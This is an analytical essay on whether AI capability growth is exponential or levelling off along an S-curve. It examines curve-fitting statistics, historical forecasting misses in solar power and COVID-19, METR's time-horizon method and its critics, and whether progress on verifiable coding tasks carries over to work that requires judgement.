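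Suppose a measurement could be anywhere from half to double the true value. An S-curve doesn't fall to half the value of its early exponential until the inflection point, where it reaches half its ceiling, so one measurement isn't enough to distinguish them until about then. Growing from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it takes about 3.2 initial doubling times, because the ratio *x*/(*K* − *x*), where *x* is the current level and *K* is the ceiling, doubles once in each of them and has to rise from 1/9 to 1. If the initial doubling time is four months, a trend can go from looking exponential to reaching half its ceiling in about 13 months.

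A second S-curve could start the same way as the original but have a ceiling ten times as high. When the original is at 1% of its ceiling, the two curves differ by less than 1%. The higher curve levels off only 3.3 doublings later, since 2^3.3 is about ten, or about 13 months later at four months per doubling. A tenfold error in the ceiling therefore hardly changes the date of the plateau. But if human level is three times the lower ceiling, the lower curve never reaches it, while the higher curve reaches it less than two years after the lower one passes a tenth of its own ceiling.

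Other S-curves slow down at different stages. The growth rate of a Gompertz curve is proportional to the logarithm of *K*/*x*, so its doubling time is already twice as long at a tenth of the ceiling as at a hundredth. Years of steady doubling are therefore good evidence against a Gompertz curve with a nearby ceiling, but not against a logistic one. A technology that improves exponentially until it hits a hard limit shows no slowdown beforehand.

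### Tests for a bend

#### Growth rate against level

One test is to plot the percentage growth rate against the level reached. An exponential gives a flat line, while a logistic gives a straight line that slopes down and reaches zero at the ceiling, *K*. In principle, a forecaster could extend that line to find *K* long before growth stopped.

A growth rate is calculated from two readings, so errors in either affect it. Suppose the readings are one initial doubling time apart and each is typically 10% off. When a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, it has grown 90% since the previous reading, while an exponential would have grown 100%. Errors in the two readings typically shift the measured growth by about 27 percentage points in either direction, enough to hide that 10-point difference. Averaging more readings helps only if their errors are independent, and they may not be if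 they all come from the same test.

#### Comparing the two models

Another approach is to fit both curves and see which is closer to the data. The logistic can always fit at least as well as the exponential because it has an extra adjustable number, its ceiling, so statisticians penalise it. Under a common rule, the Akaike information criterion, the logistic is preferred only if its total squared error, measured in units of the typical error, is lower than the exponential's by more than two.

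The table below gives rough estimates of how often this rule would select the S-curve from eight readings taken one initial doubling time apart. The middle column assumes a typical error of 10%, and the last column assumes that 95% of readings are within a factor of two of the true value.

| What the data really come from | Chance of choosing the S-curve, 10% errors | Chance of choosing the S-curve, factor-of-two errors |
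|---|---|---|
| An exponential | 8% | 8% |
| A logistic, last reading at a tenth of the ceiling | 18% | 10% |
| A logistic, last reading at half the ceiling | 94% | 28% |
| A logistic, last reading at three quarters of the ceiling | Over 99% | 50% |

The test does so badly at a tenth of the ceiling because an exponential with a doubling time just 2% longer than the original passes within 4% of all eight readings. A better fit for the exponential may therefore mean only that the bend is still too small to detect. With errors of a factor of two, the test usually fails to detect the bend even at the inflection point.

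#### Forecasting data held back

A forecaster can also check which curve better predicts readings held back from the fit, as Nagy, Sood and their colleagues did for other technologies. But this test covers only past readings. If the data run from a thousandth of the ceiling to a hundredth, the correct S-curve and the exponential differ by at most 1%. The exponential could predict the held-back readings better and still be ten times too high by the time the real curve reaches 90% of its ceiling.

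An early growth curve is easier to judge when it can be compared with similar cases that are further along. Chalmers University of Technology's *Computational “time machine” shows solar and wind on track for 2°C target* describes a model trained on 13,000 simulated worlds to relate early national trends to later global growth. The model's developers studied wind and solar power in more than 200 countries and found long steady periods interrupted by sudden spurts, often after policy changes, rather than smooth S-curves. Avi Jakhmola, the lead developer, says that when the model was given only data up to 2015, it correctly predicted what has happened since. AI forecasters can't make a similar comparison, because the leading companies draw on much the same research and are at roughly the same stage.

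#### Knowing the ceiling in advance

Knowing the ceiling independently, for example from a count of possible customers, helps most, because only the speed of growth is then left to estimate. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has fitted S-curves since the 1980s, wants a reason to expect an S-curve before fitting one. The reason he gives in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) is that something multiplies while competing for a limited resource. Customers for a product meet that condition, but it is much less clear that the abilities of AI systems do, or what the limited resource would be.

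Without such knowledge, forecasters have to estimate the strength of whatever slows growth, but *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out that early data may show no sign of the slowing.

### Errors in fitted ceilings

With perfect data, three readings are enough to find the ceiling of a logistic. If the readings *a*, *b* and *c* are equally spaced in time, then

*K* = (*b*²(*a* + *c*) − 2*abc*)/(*b*² − *ac*).

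Suppose the first two readings are 1 and 4. The ceiling then depends on the third:

| Third reading | Calculated ceiling |
|---|---|
| 13 | 40 |
| 14 | 64 |
| 15 | 136 |
| 16 | None: growth is exponential |
| 17 | None: growth is faster than exponential |

Someone who misreads 15 as 14, an error of 7%, will estimate the ceiling at less than half its true value, and someone who misreads it as 16 will conclude that there is no ceiling.

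More readings reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier generated artificial data from an S-curve, added some error, and repeatedly fitted a new S-curve as more data came in. The estimates were very bad during the exponential phase. They were still wrong with more than 40 points, well into the nearly straight middle of the curve, and became accurate only once the data began to level off. Even this test was unrealistically easy, because the data really did come from an S-curve.

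In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Debecker and Modis fitted some 35,000 curves to simulated data to measure how large the errors are. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling will be under 20% with 90% confidence. In his 2007 article, Modis gives the confidence as 95%.

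That is encouraging for forecasters already past the inflection point, but both conditions are hard to meet. A forecaster can't confirm that the data cover half the curve without knowing the ceiling. It is also hard to guarantee that the data are accurate to within 10%. When Modis updated a curve of American AIDS cases after ten years, he found that the official figures for the earlier years had changed by up to 80%.

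Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis warns that every fitting program makes the curve flatten as early and as low as it can, and that noisy data make this worse. He compensates by fitting several curves with different weights on the data and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. He replied to critics that this was within the expected error, which is fair, but the miss was in the direction he had tried to correct for.

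*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) concludes that S-curves often fit past data well but tend to forecast poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it. When forecasters refit the curve as new data arrive, they tend to place the inflection point near the present, which implies each time that growth has just begun to slow. The estimated ceiling therefore keeps rising, staying at about twice the current level.

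Early data can still rule out low ceilings. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* includes a simulation of a growing ball of cells, with 22 measurements over the first five days. They showed only that the ball's final size would be larger than anything measured so far. More accurate data allow a stronger conclusion. If a logistic curve's doubling time has lengthened by less than a third, the curve is below a quarter of its ceiling, so the ceiling is at least two doublings away. This assumes that nothing else has sped up growth and masked the slowdown.

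### Curves that forecasters misjudged

Solar power is the best-known case of people expecting growth to flatten too soon. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes yearly scenarios of the world's energy supply. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations, then projected that yearly installations would stay roughly constant. In its main 2018 scenario, the agency even projected that they would fall to 90 gigawatts by 2035, as pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported. The world installed about seven times that much in 2025.

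The IEA can partly defend its low figures because, as Pielke explains in *Hits and Misses*, its scenarios describe what could plausibly happen under stated assumptions and are not predictions. But forecasters who were trying to predict also guessed low. The research firm BloombergNEF's first-quarter forecasts have averaged about 10% below actual installations since 2011, according to pv magazine.

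Growth in yearly solar installations then slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to the industry figures in GreenTech Lead's *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025*. Plotting growth against level works quite well here because the data are accurate and the slowdown is large. The line through those three years reaches zero growth at around 700 gigawatts a year. For 2026, the IEA expects installations to fall by 14%, to 547 gigawatts, as Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*. BloombergNEF expects 556 gigawatts, after cutting its forecast for the third time this year, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026).

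Nobody can be sure yet that solar has reached its ceiling. Much of the drop comes from China, where producers must now sell their power at market prices instead of receiving fixed payments. But several large markets have more midday electricity than they can use, which looks more like saturation. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) forecasts a recovery from 2027. The IEA and BloombergNEF also expect growth to resume, but they project only 632 and 658 gigawatts for 2030, about the level of 2025.

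Some of the IEA's critics now look too optimistic. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland documented three decades of the IEA's underestimates. They added in pv magazine that the market could be expected to reach 1,000 gigawatts a year between 2025 and 2030, and might reach 3,000 during the 2030s.

Early in the COVID-19 epidemic, extending an exponential gave far too many American cases, and fitting an S-curve gave far too few. In mid-March 2020 the United States had reported about 5,000 cases, and the number was doubling at least every three days. Extending that exponential would have predicted that the whole population would be infected by early May, when the actual count was a little over a million. That spring, *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* fitted S-curves to many countries at once, so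 that data from places further along could improve the forecasts for others. It predicted a final American total of 1,760,569 cases, with 99% of them by mid-July. The country passed that total around the end of May and had reported more than 100 million cases by 2023. The paper had warned that early forecasts of epidemics are often misleading.

| Forecast | What it implied | What happened | Error |
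|---|---|---|---|
| IEA main scenario, 2018 | Solar installations shrink to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035 | 634 gigawatts in 2025 | Flattened too soon |
| UN birth-rate projections | Falling birth rates level off | Rates in many countries kept falling steadily | Flattened too soon |
| S-curve for American COVID-19 cases, 2020 | 1.76 million in total | Over 100 million by 2023 | Flattened too soon |
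| Exponential for American COVID-19 cases, March 2020 | Everyone infected by early May | A little over a million cases by then | Extended too far |
| Lopez, Keiner and Breyer | 1,000 gigawatts of solar a year by 2030 | About 550 expected in 2026, and 650 in 2030 | Probably extended too far |
| Airspeed doubling every 12 years | About 39,000 miles an hour today | Record of about 2,200 since 1976 | Extended too far |

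Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the UN example and also includes an S-curve that a Wharton team fitted to AI time horizons. Birth rates have to stop falling eventually, and South Korea's may have done so last year, but the UN kept expecting the decline to stop immediately.

These cases show that both mistakes happen, but not which is more common. Alexander chose examples of people who predicted flattening too soon, and nobody keeps a list of the times forecasters predicted it correctly.

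The size of each error depends on how far ahead one forecasts. Suppose AI is at a tenth of its ceiling and its initial doubling time was four months. One forecaster extends the exponential, and another fits an S-curve with a ceiling at twice the present level. After 13 months, the exponential is twice the true value, while the S-curve is at least 2.5 times too low. After 25 months, the exponential is ten times too high and the S-curve about 4.5 times too low. In this example, the exponential is more accurate for the first year or so, but later even an S-curve with a badly wrong ceiling is more accurate.

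### Judging a trend by its age

A trend's age may help predict when it will bend, even if the data and the theory don't. Alexander suggests Lindy's law as the default for anyone who regards AI progress as a mystery. Many people date the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. Alexander calculates that it has a 22% chance of ending within the next two years.

The number follows from assuming that we are seeing the trend at a random moment in its life, so the share already past is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A seven-year-old trend will end within two years only if it lasts less than nine years in total, which means that more than seven ninths of its life has already passed. The chance of that is two ninths, or 22%. In general, a trend of age *t* has an *s*/(*t* + *s*) chance of ending within the next *s* years, which is nearly the same formula as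 Laplace's rule gives.

Seven years is the median remaining time in this calculation, although Alexander describes it as the expected time "on average". The mean is infinite. If the mean were seven years, with a distribution of the same family, the trend would have about a 40% chance of ending within two years.

The answer also depends on when the trend began:

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of ending within 20 years |
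|---|---|---|---|
| The neural-network successes of 2012 | 14 years | 13% | 59% |
| The usual date for the current era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 74% |
| The steeper rise in Epoch AI's index since 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 91% |

In all three rows, the trend is more likely than not to end within 20 years. Lindy's law is therefore a good reply to someone who is sure that AI is about to stall, but it doesn't support extending the exponential for decades.

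The law also doesn't predict how the trend will end. Alexander applies it to the time until a trend changes shape, which includes speeding up. The doubling time of METR's time horizon has already fallen from about seven months to 3.6. If that counts as the end of the old trend, the timing should restart from the change. Otherwise, only slowdowns should count as endings, and 22% is too high for the chance of a stall if some trends end by accelerating.

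The assumption that people ask at a random moment in a trend's life is also doubtful. They rarely ask how long a trend will last until it has become impressive. If interest peaks late in the trend's life, most people who ask are nearer its end than its beginning, and the rule will lead them to overestimate how much longer it will last.

Finally, the rule is for people who know only the trend's age. As Alexander says, it is better to understand what drives the trend, and forecasters do know something about the chips, electricity and money behind AI. In 1970, airspeed records had been rising for 67 years, so Lindy's law would have given only an 8% chance that the rise would end within six years, as it did in 1976. An engineer who knew how few customers would pay to fly faster had good reason to put the chance much higher.

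## Is measured AI progress levelling off?

Measured AI progress was not levelling off as of November 2026, at least on the measure that forecasters watch most closely, METR's time horizon. Faisal reports that its doubling time had fallen from about seven months to about 3.6 months by the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November. The doubling time would have lengthened if progress were levelling off along an S-curve.

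But a time horizon is a statistical estimate, and three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have fitted an S-curve to METR's data, with an inflection point in June 2025. To judge between the two readings, we need to know how METR converts successes and failures into a length of time.

### From test results to a trend line

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out METR's method formally before criticising it. It has five steps:

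1. METR collects software tasks and times people on them. There were 228 in the version of January 2026, from looking up a fact to machine-learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours. Engineers typically make about four attempts at each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate.
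2. Each AI attempts each task about eight times without help, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. A program scores the result.
3. For each AI, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*: log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*). A higher *α* means a more capable AI, and a higher *β* means that success falls off more sharply as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses *p* = 0.5. The left side is zero there, so log₂(*t*) = *α*/*β*.
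5. METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date, for models that set a record when they came out, and draws a straight line through the points. The slope gives the doubling time.

With time measured in minutes, a hypothetical AI with *α* = 4 and *β* = 0.5 has a horizon of 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. Under the curve, it has a 74% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 28% chance of completing a 16-hour one. Its 80% horizon is only 37 minutes.

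The 80% figure is calculated from the same two numbers as the 50% figure, so it isn't a separate measurement. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) points out that, as a result, an AI that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a *lower* 80% horizon, because the fitted curve becomes flatter, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks.

To a large extent, an AI with a 50% horizon of four hours reliably solves some four-hour tasks and reliably fails others, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at one task by one AI were all successes or all failures. If the attempts were independent, about 60% would be.

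### How the doubling time has changed

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. That raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives doubling times for both sets:

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using the old estimates for models before 2023 |
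| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR's "seven months" is the first row rounded up, and 131 days is about 4.3 months. In both columns, growth is faster when the trend starts later, so the revision enlarged the acceleration but did not create it. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The choice of tasks alone therefore changed the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

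The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which would be a further acceleration compared with 131 days but a slowdown compared with 89. I wouldn't trust either comparison, because the figures cover different periods and METR had added much longer tasks by November.

 Neither comparison shows growth returning to the old pace of seven months, though.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* reports that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, takes up more of a company's computing power. A company can expand this training very quickly while it uses a small share of that power, but once the share is large, the training can grow only about as fast as the whole computing budget. In November the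 pace was still about tenfold a year, so the predicted slowdown had not begun, though a year of the forecast period remains.

Epoch AI's index has risen faster since 2024, which also points to acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports the same conclusion, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

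### How uncertain the newest values are

METR's error ranges are wide, and widest for the best models. The ranges below are meant to contain the true value 95% of the time.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
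| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

According to Faisal, by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week (40 hours), but models still did worse than people on work that requires judgement.

The top of the range for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap of 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the November pace. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had few tasks left that the model couldn't do. Locating an AI's horizon requires both tasks it can do and tasks it can't.

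Long tasks are also the least well measured. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human completion times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot*, an earlier post from December 2025, counted just 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. Most of the 14 involved cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning engineering, which OpenAI had openly targeted in training its Codex models. Some of the measured growth may therefore reflect practice on similar problems.

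Mistakes in the analysis matter less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting error that had inflated recent time horizons. Correcting it lowered them by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling.

Wide error ranges have little effect on the long-term trend because the horizon has grown so much. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, it grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.6 months. The doubling time would be 5.4 months if the true value for Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of its range, and 3.5 months if it were at the top. Errors this large could easily hide a slowdown in the last few months, but they could not explain the growth before it.

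METR also measures only some of the public models. It says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of results, that it may skip releases for lack of capacity. The chart leaves out models that companies have built but not released.

### The S-curve with a bend in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, make the most developed case that the growth is not exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for the 15 models that set records between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and found an inflection point at 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve, but found an inflection point far in the future.

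They offer a reason for a bend as well. In their view, AI has improved through two technologies. One is the base model, which developers improved by adding data and making it larger until the cost became prohibitive. The other is reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI introduced models trained to do this in September 2024. Ge and his co-authors combine the two as

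horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning),

where base and reasoning each follow their own S-curve over time, and reasoning is zero for models without it. Fitted to METR's data, the base curve has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. Reasoning took over just as the base models were flattening, so the total went on looking exponential. Unless somebody finds another breakthrough of the same size, it should then level off.

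When several parts multiply, their percentage growth rates add up. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of any number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, while all the curves do. As each curve flattens, the product loses that curve's contribution to its growth. With four equal parts, compared with the initial doubling time, the doubling time is a third longer after the first inflection point, twice as long after the second and four times as long after the third, and growth stops after the fourth.

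METR's doubling times have become shorter instead. The S-curve theory can account for this if a new technology arrives late and adds its own growth, as reasoning did. But if a new S-curve can be added whenever progress continues, the theory is very hard to refute, and it can't be used to date the plateau until someone knows no more breakthroughs are coming.

#### Errors of 27 against 340

The statistical case rests on how closely each curve fits the 15 horizons. A lower mean squared error is better.

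| Curve | Numbers describing the trend | What the fitting tried to match | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One S-curve | 3 | Horizons | 27 |
| Base and reasoning as S-curves | 6 | Success on individual tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 2 | Logarithms of horizons | 340 |
| Base and reasoning as exponentials | 6 | Success on individual tasks | 2,875 |

The size of these errors shows that the horizons are measured in minutes. The single S-curve typically misses by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18, but this difference is a poor test of which curve is right.

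When a curve's fit is measured by squared error in minutes, the newest models contribute nearly all of the error. The models from 2019 to 2023 hardly affect the result, even though they show growth over several orders of magnitude. A curve that gives GPT-4 a horizon of ten minutes instead of five is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 25 to the sum of squares. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 173 minutes, adds about 300, and a 50-minute miss on that model would account for half of the total error of METR's exponential.

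The single S-curve also had an unfair advantage because it was fitted to minimise this exact error, while METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm. The last row of the table shows how much this matters. The model in that row becomes METR's exponential when the contribution of reasoning is set to zero, so it could have scored 340 too. It scored 2,875 because the researchers had fitted it to something else.

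The S-curve has an extra adjustable number, and Ge and colleagues tested it on the same points they used to fit it. Only three of the 15 models were released after the supposed inflection point, including GPT-5, for which METR's error range at the time was 68 to 281 minutes. Because the models attempt the same tasks, their errors are partly correlated, so the order of the points is more reliable than the ranges suggest. Even so, an average error of 5 minutes implies far more precision than the data can support.

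The three researchers concede most of this. They call the comparison of errors unfair, say that nobody has validated the assumption that the parts multiply, and acknowledge that two parts may be too few. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and think the data alone can't rule out either view. They say they aimed only to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they are right about that.

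#### The models that came next

Their curves can now be tested against models they did not include. METR originally estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, the record-setting models on either side of 6 June 2025. The single S-curve reaches half its ceiling on that date, so it must level off at roughly 200 minutes. METR's revised tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about 310 minutes, a little over five hours.

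Opus 4.5 already had a horizon of 5.3 hours, though its error range includes lower values. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the preprint, had a horizon of 12 hours, and even the low end of its wide error range is just above the ceiling. A horizon of a working week is about eight times the ceiling.

The two-part model did better because it follows METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattens only afterwards. Doubling GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes every 196 days gives about six and a half hours by that date. The reasoning part can at most double after its inflection point, which suggests a plateau near 13 hours, or somewhat higher if the base part still had room to grow. Adding 55% to account for the revised tasks raises this to 20 hours, about half of what the best AI models manage now. This is a rough comparison across different sets of tasks, but the model's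 forecast was already too low before its plateau was due.

Ge and colleagues also suggest that growth might be linear. A straight line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour and Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, nine months apart, reaches about 11 hours in November 2026, which is too low by a factor of nearly four.

### Is every tenfold step the same size?

Nguyen and Fithian show that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two steps look equal on METR's logarithmic chart.

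Nguyen and Fithian analysed 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks using item-response theory, a statistical method behind many standardised tests. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI together, based on which tasks each AI got right. METR assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the time a human needs doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data. They found that difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI that can do typical three-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to do typical half-hour ones, and its time horizon will rise sharply as it gains that ability.

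To test this, they split the tasks into five groups, fitted the model to four and predicted success on the fifth. Their version predicted better than METR's method on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest AIs, the two methods nearly agree.

This weakens the evidence from that period, when the horizon could grow quickly without a large gain in ability, but it doesn't explain the recent growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the flat stretch in February 2025, with a horizon of an hour, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon twelve times as long a year later. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. METR doesn't use release dates to calculate horizons, so its method doesn't force the points onto a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian also found that their own ability scores, once rescaled,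 almost exactly match the logarithms of METR's horizons. METR may therefore have been measuring ability quite well but expressing it in slightly misleading numbers of minutes.

Their more worrying point concerns tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the set they analysed. Nobody knows how difficulty rises with length beyond that. If there is another stretch where difficulty barely rises, horizons will grow quickly from a week to a month while ability barely changes. If difficulty rises steeply, horizons will stall even though AIs are improving as fast as before. A future slowdown or burst in METR's chart could therefore come from the tasks rather than from a change in the pace of AI progress.

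### Errors in the human times

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, but it may come from a handful of people or a guess. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less secure:

- Including the uncertainty in human times widened their error ranges by 14%.
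- Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47%, since people who gave up might have needed longer than those who finished.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the November pace it would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about four months.

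Errors that grow with task length matter more, because they change the slope of the trend. METR may have given harder tasks to better engineers, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and that the available data could not test. If a typical engineer would need twice the recorded time on tasks near Opus 4.6's horizon, but the times near GPT-4's horizon are right, then the growth between the two models includes one more doubling, and the doubling time falls from 4.6 months to 4.0. If METR's guesses for long tasks are instead double the true times, the doubling time rises to 5.2 months, so neither error would turn exponential growth into a plateau.

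### Which ceilings are still possible?

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models of progress to the January data. The models fit about equally well but gave very different forecasts. As with any early growth curve, the data can rule out a low ceiling on progress but not a high one.

The least favourable reading of METR's figures gives a rough idea of how low the ceiling could be. If the doubling time really did lengthen from 89 days to 110 during 2026, and the horizon follows a logistic curve, then the horizon *x* is about 19% of the ceiling *K*, because the doubling time lengthens by a factor of 1/(1 − *x*/*K*). With *x* at 40 hours, the ceiling would be around 210 hours, or five working weeks, and the curve would reach 90% of it by early 2028. If the doubling time has not lengthened, the data cannot be used to estimate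 a ceiling.

METR's record therefore rules out an S-curve that flattens at a few hours and linear growth at the pace of 2025, but it is consistent with an S-curve that flattens at a month or a year of work, or an exponential that stops abruptly when money or electricity runs short. Nobody knows what horizon human-level AI requires, so we can't tell whether a five-week ceiling would keep AI below human level.

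## Does progress on measured tasks carry over to most cognitive work?

METR's time horizon covers tasks in software engineering and machine-learning research. Human-level AI would also have to edit a newspaper, run a negotiation and decide which research project to fund. If AI keeps improving at the measured tasks but not at the rest, the horizon could grow for decades without bringing human-level AI any closer, and a 100-year forecast could still be right.

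### Why the measured tasks might mislead

METR chose its tasks to capture the skills needed for research and software engineering. Understanding AI points out that these tasks, like those in most AI benchmarks, are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while much human work isn't. An engineer who has to speed up a slow program can time it, but a manager who has to improve a company's hiring must first work out what is wrong from colleagues' conflicting accounts, and may not learn for a year whether the changes helped.

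The features that make a task easy to measure also make it easy to train on. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever worked, so it requires a way to grade each attempt. A computer can grade a million attempts at a coding problem, but nobody can do that for hiring policies. AI companies therefore train hardest on the kinds of task that are easiest to measure, and AI may be improving fastest on those tasks.

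Epoch AI found some support for this when it looked for acceleration in AI progress. Progress had sped up on three of its measures, all of which concentrate on programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that models take without external tools, which is a setup companies have not focused on in recent training. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models arrived, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

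METR has acknowledged from the start that progress on measured tasks may not carry over to other work. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the models of the day almost always succeeded at short tasks but could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's. Similarly, in September, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the new model could fully automate AI research.

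### Tasks that require judgement

For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks with no automatic check. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

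The same summary describes the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with a verdict that none of the designs was useful, but by either account models are much closer to METR's standard than they were in 2025.

These results are good evidence that AI is worse at judgement than at coding, but they reveal little about how fast it is catching up, because grades like "borderline" aren't numerical and can't be extrapolated, and the graders all work for one organisation. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

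### Real work at OpenAI

OpenAI has measured the share of delegated tasks that its agents completed without help, using work that its researchers actually needed. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
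| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rose quickly, but researchers were also delegating different tasks by October. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers had learned to pick tasks agents are good at, and understate it if they had started giving agents harder work.

The results also varied by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. The agents did worse at writing this code than at monitoring, so the results don't fit a simple division between coding, which AI does well, and judgement, which it does badly. A computer can test much of the inference code, but the code has to fit into a large existing system. Whether a task is self-contained may matter as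 much as whether a computer can check it.

In interviews, OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The curve that METR fits to its own results gives a rough time horizon for each of OpenAI's success rates. For the two groups of tasks, the calculation below uses lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

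| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

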